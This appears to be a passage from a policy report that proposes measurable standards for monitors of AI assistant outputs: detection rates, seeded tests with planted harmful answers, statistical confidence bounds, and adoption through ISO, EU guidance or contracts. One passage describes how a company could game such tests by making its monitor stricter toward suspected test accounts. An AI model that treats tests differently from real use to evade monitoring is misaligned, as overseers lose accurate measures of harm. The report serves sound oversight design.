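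Choosing these percentages means deciding how much harm to accept. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) want a public authority to make that kind of decision by setting an acceptable failure rate for an AI system and the conditions in which it applies. A statistical test then checks whether the system stays below that rate. They borrow the idea from aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion operating hours. Their proposal is for certifying AI systems before release, but the same division of labour would suit monitors in use, because engineers can measure a detection rate but have no special authority to decide how many customers may receive dangerous advice.

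*Governance-as-Code* (2026) gives the provider a larger part in setting the figure. It turns the AI Act's "appropriate" level of robustness into a pass mark, which is the higher of two numbers:

pass mark = max(floor, claimed level − tolerated loss)

Suppose the documentation for the company's monitor claims a detection rate of 96 per cent, the company tolerates a loss of 3 points, and the floor is 90 per cent. The pass mark is then 93 per cent. If the company claims only 91 per cent, the pass mark is the floor of 90 per cent. The formula holds companies to their claims but also gives them a reason to claim less, so the level of the floor matters a great deal. *Governance-as-Code* would take the floor from a published benchmark or a harmonised standard, but there is not yet an agreed benchmark or standard for output monitors.

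*ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a scheme for finding gaps in AI Act compliance, also requires absolute figures. Under the scheme, a provider has a gap if it measures performance but promises only to be "better than baseline", or if it tests thoroughly before release but has no live monitoring. A dashboard or an alert seems to be enough to close the second gap, whereas the draft also requires the monitor to catch something.

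Under the last part of the draft, on failure, only some questions go to staff, because shutting down the whole assistant is also costly. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) proves that a regulator who counts only failures will prefer to withdraw a deteriorating AI system however expensive the replacement is. Suppose the assistant deteriorates until one answer in 500 is harmful, while human staff give one harmful answer in 2,000. Moving all 100,000 daily messages to staff would prevent 150 harmful answers a day. If staff cost €2 more per message, the company would pay an extra €200,000 a day, or about €1,333 per harmful answer prevented. Moving only the questions about dangerous products would prevent the worst harmful answers for much less.

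### Why one number is not enough

Suppose the monitor checks 98 per cent of answers and detects 95 per cent of the harmful ones it checks, but reviewers deal with only 60 per cent of the alerts in time. If the steps are independent, the share of harmful answers that the company deals with is

0.98 × 0.95 × 0.60 ≈ 0.56

or about 56 of the 100 a day. The company could still truthfully advertise a detection rate of 95 per cent. If reviewers dealt with 90 per cent of alerts in time, the total would rise to 84.

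The steps may not be independent. If the unchecked 2 per cent of answers come from a phone app that produces 20 per cent of the harmful ones, the monitor checks only 80 per cent of harmful answers, and the total falls from 56 to about 46. A tester can avoid this problem by planting harmful answers in every channel, in proportion to the number each produces, and counting how many the company deals with in time. This count would not be enough by itself either, because a company could score perfectly by holding back every answer, and one that scored badly would not know which step to repair.

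*Policy Cards* (2025), a proposal for machine-readable rules for AI agents, includes numerical targets in its example of a patient triage system. The median case must reach a clinician within 15 minutes, and clinicians must later judge 90 per cent of the system's escalations justified. Some events, such as the system making a diagnosis on its own, count as automatic failures and trigger a prepared plan for undoing changes.

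Two of these measures would work badly for the assistant. A company could meet a target for the median handling time by handling 51 per cent of alerts within 14 minutes and the rest the next day, so the draft sets a time limit for 90 per cent of alerts instead. The share of alerts that are justified falls as harmful answers become rarer, so a company that improved its assistant would find a fixed target for that share harder to meet.

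A ceiling on the false alarm rate stops a monitor from holding back tens of thousands of harmless answers. A ceiling of 1 per cent is generous, since it still allows 999 false alarms a day. But the response target gives the company its own reason to do better, because it needs fewer reviewers if there are fewer false alarms.

### Testing with planted answers

To run the seeded test, the tester opens ordinary-looking customer accounts and asks ordinary questions. Before the monitor reads the replies to those accounts, the company's system replaces some of them with harmful answers the tester has prepared. No real customer sees the planted answers. Asking dangerous questions instead would work less well, because the assistant might answer them safely and the monitor would have nothing to detect. A few engineers must know about the test, but the reviewers should not.

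A monitor that catches exactly 95 per cent of harmful answers has a chance of 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 per cent, of catching 59 in a row. If a monitor catches all 59, the tester can therefore be 95 per cent confident that its detection rate for such answers is above 95 per cent. In general, after *n* tests without a miss, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the miss rate is below

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

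deVadoss uses the same bound to certify that a whole AI deployment fails rarely enough. To support a detection rate above 90 per cent takes 29 tests without a miss, and to support one above 99 per cent takes 299.

A test that allows no misses will often fail a good monitor. One that catches 99 per cent of harmful answers has only a 55 per cent chance of catching all 59 planted answers. The draft therefore uses 300 planted answers and allows up to 20 misses. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of harmful answers has about a 3 per cent chance of passing, while one that catches 95 per cent has about a 92 per cent chance.

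Reviewers could instead read a random sample of the answers that the monitor did not flag, but this takes far more work because so few of them are harmful. With a detection rate of 95 per cent and a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, the monitor leaves about 98,900 answers a day unflagged, five of them harmful. A reviewer would have to read about 20,000 to find one, which takes 21 working days at 30 seconds an answer. To support a detection rate above 95 per cent this way, reviewers would have to read about 59,000 unflagged answers without finding a harmful one. That is a thousand times as many as in the seeded test, because only one answer in a thousand is harmful.

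Real traffic is the better source for the other figures. Reviewers already look at every alarm, so the company can count the false ones as they come up. It can calculate coverage by comparing the number of answers checked with the number sent. For response times, it should record the time of each alert and, in line with Janssen's argument about logs, who had the authority to act and how long they had.

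A company that fails can try again without fixing its monitor. A monitor with a 5 per cent chance of passing each test has a 40 per cent chance of passing at least one of ten. One remedy that deVadoss analyses is to halve the permitted chance of a false pass at each attempt. To show that its monitor catches at least 95 per cent of harmful answers, the company would have to catch all of 72 planted answers at the first attempt, 86 at the second and 99 at the third. This keeps the total chance of a false pass below 5 per cent, but it also makes good monitors more likely to fail at each new attempt. One that catches 99 per cent of harmful answers has only a 37 per cent chance of passing the third test. The draft's limit of two failures is cruder but easier to explain.

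### When planted answers differ from real ones

A seeded test measures how well a monitor catches planted harmful answers, which may not resemble the ones the assistant actually produces. Suppose the tester plants the kinds of failure that make up 70 per cent of the assistant's harmful answers, and the monitor catches 98 per cent of those but only 40 per cent of the rest. The test result would be 98 per cent, but the monitor would catch only about 81 per cent of all the assistant's harmful answers. Planting more answers of the same kinds would make the tester more confident in the 98 per cent figure without correcting it.

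The company's record of past alarms is the easiest source of answers to plant, but probably the worst, because the monitor caught them all. Customer complaints, accidents at other companies and answers that specialists write for the test are better sources. The tester should also vary the wording. Levy and Perl cite research in which trivial changes to a prompt made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20 per cent of the time. A monitor built on a language model may be similarly sensitive. Planting only answers that two experts agree on makes the test fairer, but also easier than real traffic, where many cases are borderline.

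A targeted review can reveal failures that the tester did not think of. Suppose 2,000 of the unflagged answers mention chemicals, including four of the five harmful ones. A reviewer who reads only those 2,000 will find one harmful answer in every 500, instead of one in 20,000. If many of the failures concern a product the tests have never covered, the tester can add that product to the tests.

Companies may also learn to recognise the test, as Volkswagen did with its emissions software, which researchers from West Virginia University helped to expose by measuring cars on the road. A company could cheat in the same way by, for example, making its monitor stricter with newly opened accounts. Under deVadoss's formula for this effect, if a monitor misses 20 per cent of real harmful answers but recognises 80 per cent of the planted ones and flags all of those, it misses only 4 per cent of the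 planted answers overall. It would pass the draft's detection test about 99 times in 100 for each kind of harmful answer.

deVadoss's remedy is an audit that uses real traffic. The auditor secretly chooses in advance, at random, which outputs to examine, and publishes a coded record of the choice that nobody can read or alter. After the outputs have gone out, the auditor reveals the selection and has them judged. The company cannot treat the audited outputs differently, because it does not know which they are, and the auditor cannot swap them for others. deVadoss has tested these ideas only in simulations.

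Such an audit suits the CV-screening tool much better than the assistant, because 300 of the 9,000 applicants the tool rejects each month are suitable. For the assistant, the audit would be as expensive as any other random review, and a regulator would have to rely on varied accounts, secrecy and penalties for treating suspected tests differently.

### Objections to setting numbers

Thresholds become outdated, which is a good reason to put them in an annex that a regulator can revise every year, and to let test results expire. Rao and colleagues quote a warning that standards written today are unlikely to be sufficient in a year. A detection rate of 90 per cent may soon be too easy, or customers may start asking about products that no test covers. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends setting tolerances for false alarms and misses, and recalibrating the monitor at set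 intervals, such as monthly or quarterly, and after events such as a model update. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) suggests requiring AI to match human performance at first and raising the standard as AI improves. For a monitor, this would mean giving the same planted answers to trained reviewers and using their score as the minimum.

The burden on small firms is a stronger objection, because the size of a seeded test does not depend on how many customers a firm has. Suppose preparing and checking one planted answer takes an expert 15 minutes, at €100 an hour. The draft's 600 answers then cost €15,000. That is small compared with the €400,000 a year the larger company spends on its monitor, but a shop whose assistant answers 1,000 messages a day might spend less than €15,000 on its entire monitor.

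Sharing planted answers would reduce the cost. The dangers of bleach are the same at every shop, so one set of answers about cleaning products could serve them all, and only the answers about refunds and prices would need rewriting. A regulator could also accept a smaller test, such as 29 planted answers with no misses. Similarly, Article 63 of the European Union's amended AI Act lets small and medium-sized firms meet some quality management requirements in a simplified way, as long as this does not lower the level of protection. The draft also lets firms find cheap solutions. For example, a shop that cannot afford reviewers at night could have its assistant replace every flagged answer with a message saying that someone will reply in the morning.

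Privacy is less of an obstacle to the test than to monitoring in general, because the planted conversations are invented and the tester needs only the counts and response times, not the company's logs. But the monitor has to check almost every real answer, and reviewers see the ones it flags. Rao and colleagues note that even timestamps and details of an AI agent's activity can help outsiders identify its user. They also report that companies may be unable to share logs legally without consent, or may have promised business customers not to. A company can reduce the intrusion, though not eliminate it, by having software check most answers without storing them for longer than the law requires, and by showing reviewers only flagged conversations.

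Providers often cannot see the traffic they would have to monitor, for example when a retailer runs the CV tool on its own computers. Article 72 of the AI Act refers to data that deployers "may" provide, which does not clearly oblige them to provide any, and it excludes sensitive operational data held by law-enforcement authorities. A rule could require the provider to prepare fictional applications that the tool had scored low even though the candidates were suitable, and require the retailer to mix them into the recruiter's review queue. The retailer would then report only how many of these the recruiter identified as suitable and how quickly, so no real applicant's CV would leave the company.

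Some harms are too rare or too vague to count. A tester can plant 300 examples of a harm that happens once a year, but those examples are largely guesses, so a good score deserves less trust. When a harm is vague, judges disagree about which answers are bad, as psychiatrists did about replies on suicide. Dussert proposes treating disagreement among automated judges as a sign that a person should decide. A rule could likewise measure detection only on clear cases and require human review of disputed ones. The hardest cases would then fall under a process requirement, which is probably the best a rule can do for some harms. A rule should still measure outcomes for errors that anyone can check, such as a false refund deadline.

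### Three ways to adopt it

ISO could amend control A.6.2.6, which now requires an organisation only to define and document how it operates its system. The new wording might read: *The organisation shall monitor the AI system's outputs during operation. It shall set minimum levels for coverage, detection and timely response, and a maximum for false alarms. It shall test these at planned intervals using known harmful outputs, and correct any shortfall.*

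This wording contains no percentages because ISO/IEC 42001 applies to every kind of organisation. A company could still set itself a detection rate of 20 per cent, but it would have to write that figure down, and a client could ask to see it. The change would also be slow, because a draft standard needs consensus in the technical committee and then approval from at least 75 per cent of the national member bodies that vote (ISO, 2026). The final draft must meet the same conditions. ISO normally reviews a standard within five years of publication, so it should review ISO/IEC 42001 by 2028.

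The European Commission has an earlier opportunity in the template for post-market monitoring plans, which it must publish as guidance by 2 September 2027. The template could include a row for each part of the draft, so that a provider would have to fill in a detection rate or leave an obvious blank. But the Commission calls the template voluntary in a notice reposted on the European Office of Cyprus' page *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. The guidance also won't normally apply to the customer-service assistant, because it covers only high-risk systems.

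The Commission will have little chance to try out such a template first. Under the amended AI Act, each EU country has until 2 August 2027 to set up at least one regulatory sandbox, where companies can test AI systems under supervision. The guidance is due only a month later. Countries that already have a sandbox, such as Spain, could run seeded tests in it sooner.

Contracts are the quickest way to impose an outcome-based requirement. A company that buys its assistant from a software vendor could require the vendor's monitor to pass the test, reserve the right to plant answers at any time, and pay less or leave if the monitor fails. Vendors in Burnat and Davidson's model do just enough to meet the buyer's visible requirement, so it helps to require a measured detection rate rather than a set of documents. In the model, strong independent audit rights also increase prevention, even when switching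 vendors would be very expensive for the buyer. But Burnat and Davidson warn that the parties to an audit may negotiate over its data, its measures and the right to publish its results.

People harmed by bad outputs have no part in these negotiations. A retailer may not pay extra to protect applicants it will never meet, and a small buyer may have to accept a large vendor's terms. Public agencies have more bargaining power and a clearer duty to the public, so they are the most promising buyers to start with.

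| Route | Who would have to comply | Who sets the figures | Earliest effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amended control A.6.2.6 | Certified organisations that adopt the control | The organisation | After ISO's votes, probably 2028 or later | Organisations can set easy targets |
| Commission guidance | Nobody strictly; it guides providers of high-risk systems in the EU | The provider, following the template | December 2027 | The template is voluntary and most chatbots fall outside it |
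| Contracts and procurement | Vendors that sign | The buyer and the vendor | The next contract | The people at risk have no say |

ISO and the Commission have little evidence for choosing a minimum detection rate. If several large buyers tested monitors with the same planted answers and published the scores, both bodies could see what good monitors achieve and set a minimum that competent firms can meet.
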